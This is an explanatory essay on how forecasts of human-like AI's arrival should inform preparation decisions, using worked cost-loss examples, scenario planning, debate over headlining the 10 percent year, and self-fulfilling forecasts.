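Nadia, the invented forecaster, gives human-like AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. In this example, preparing costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 10. She thinks that if human-like AI doesn't arrive within a year, new evidence is equally likely to move her forecast to 5 percent or to about 40 percent. At 5 percent she won't prepare, and her expected loss is 0.5. At 40 percent she will prepare, at a cost of 1. If human-like AI doesn't arrive in that year, her average expected cost is therefore 0.75, which is less than the 1 unit it costs to prepare now.

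But the AI might arrive while she waits, and then she would lose 10. If the chance of that is x, waiting costs

10x + 0.75(1 − x),

which is less than 1 only if x is below 2.7 percent. Nadia gives a 3 percent chance of arrival in 2027, so waiting would cost her 1.03 and she should just about prepare now. With a constant yearly chance of 6.9 percent, waiting would cost 1.39. And if she expected the evidence to move her only to 15 or 35 percent, it couldn't change her decision, so there would be no point in waiting for it.

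This assumes that preparing next year would cost the same and work as well. Often it won't, and then it makes sense to start whatever takes longest now and leave the rest for later.

### Scenarios instead of probabilities?

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time debating exact probabilities and to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. For AI, planners would also ask for conditional forecasts like Nadia's.

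They would time each response to the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should follow demonstrations of dangerous abilities, even in systems that aren't on sale. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, but the programmes that deliver it take years of legislation and administrative work to set up.

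Sarma and colleagues also want planners to name triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help. They warn against making the response automatic, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and AI has already passed many that once seemed remarkable, none of which changed policy much. That is fair, but a trigger is easy to ignore if nobody has to act on it. An agency could at least promise to publish a new forecast and review its plans within, say, two months of a trigger being met.

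The harder problem comes when there isn't enough money to prepare for every scenario. Suppose an agency has 2 units to spend and three plans that cost 1 unit each. The numbers are invented:

| Scenario | Loss the plan avoids | Chance by the end of 2030 | Expected saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like AI | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Severe pandemic | 15 | 20% | 3.0 |
| Extreme solar storm | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |

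If the agency looked only at how bad each event would be, it would prepare for the storm and the pandemic, with an expected saving of 3.8 units. If it also used the probabilities, it would prepare for the pandemic and AI, with an expected saving of 5.5. It can't avoid judging probabilities by calling all three scenarios "plausible", since that is just a vaguer judgement of probability. But its estimate for human-like AI can be rough, because the AI plan beats the storm plan as long as the chance is above 8 percent.

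Sarma and colleagues make a stronger case when they recommend spending that would be useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice for extinction risk, preferring policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. Cheap, broadly useful measures are easy to justify, but they may not be enough if human-like AI is four years away.

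More expensive measures need some estimate of the odds. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for planning around early dates: being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. They also point out that, taken far enough, this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Premature regulation also has drawbacks, such as rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. An estimate of the odds limits how much spending or regulation the argument can justify.

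### Should the headline be the 10 percent year?

Some campaigners for a global pause in AI development want forecasters to lead with the year by which AGI is 10 percent likely, rather than the median year. They treat that earlier year as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. They argue that if astronomers saw a 10 percent chance of aliens landing this year, governments wouldn't plan around the year when a landing became more likely than not.

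In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of machines that can do every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Someone who would start preparing at a 10 percent chance, but saw only the median year of 2047, could start twenty years late.

But 10 percent is the right threshold only when preparing costs a tenth of the loss it avoids. A pause would cost far more than a small team of testers, so it should require a higher probability, unless it prevents a far larger loss. The campaigners think it does, because they expect AGI to lead quickly to extinction. That step is uncertain too. If someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by some year, and extinction a 10 percent chance if it does, their estimates imply a 1 percent risk of extinction from AGI that arrives by then. The definition of AGI also matters, because some of the forecasts that reach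 10 percent earliest are for systems that pass a short list of tests, and such systems needn't be dangerous.

A 10 percent date will also usually pass without the event. In Müller and Bostrom's survey the 10 percent year was 2022, and a headline of "human-level AI by 2022" would now look like a false alarm. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied false alarms in weather warnings. If false alarms make people less likely to act, forecasters can do more good by setting the warning threshold above the cost-loss ratio. Announcing a new "10 percent year" every year or two could likewise make the public less likely to act on AI forecasts.

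Early dates also depend heavily on the question format. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for when the chance would reach 10 percent was 5 years away in one format and 10 years away in the other. A headline that gives both the 10 percent year and the median would be safer than one that gives only one of them.

### Forecasts that change their own chances

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry built its plans around that pace, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match it. A forecast that human-like AI will arrive early could similarly attract money and talented researchers, which would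 speed its arrival. It could also alarm governments into regulating AI, which would delay it.

A forecaster can allow for this in principle. Suppose the chance of human-like AI by 2030 would be 20 percent if nobody published a forecast, and that publicity adds a fifth of whatever figure an influential forecaster gives. The forecast p that takes account of its own effect solves

p = 20 + 0.2p,

which gives 25 percent. If she published 40 percent instead, investors would respond, but the true chance would rise only to 28. If the main effect were regulation, so that the chance was 30 − 0.2p, the honest figure would again be 25 percent, and publishing 40 would lower the true chance to 22. In practice nobody knows the size of these effects, and one person's forecast probably has very little. The effect of many similar forecasts together could be much larger.

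This also makes it harder to decide what a forecast implies. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined an asteroid on course for Earth that people were certain to deflect. The chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection mission for that reason would be a terrible mistake. Similarly, if Nadia's 25 percent is low partly because she expects governments to limit AI, a government can't cite it as a reason not to impose limits. It needs her estimate of the probability without them.
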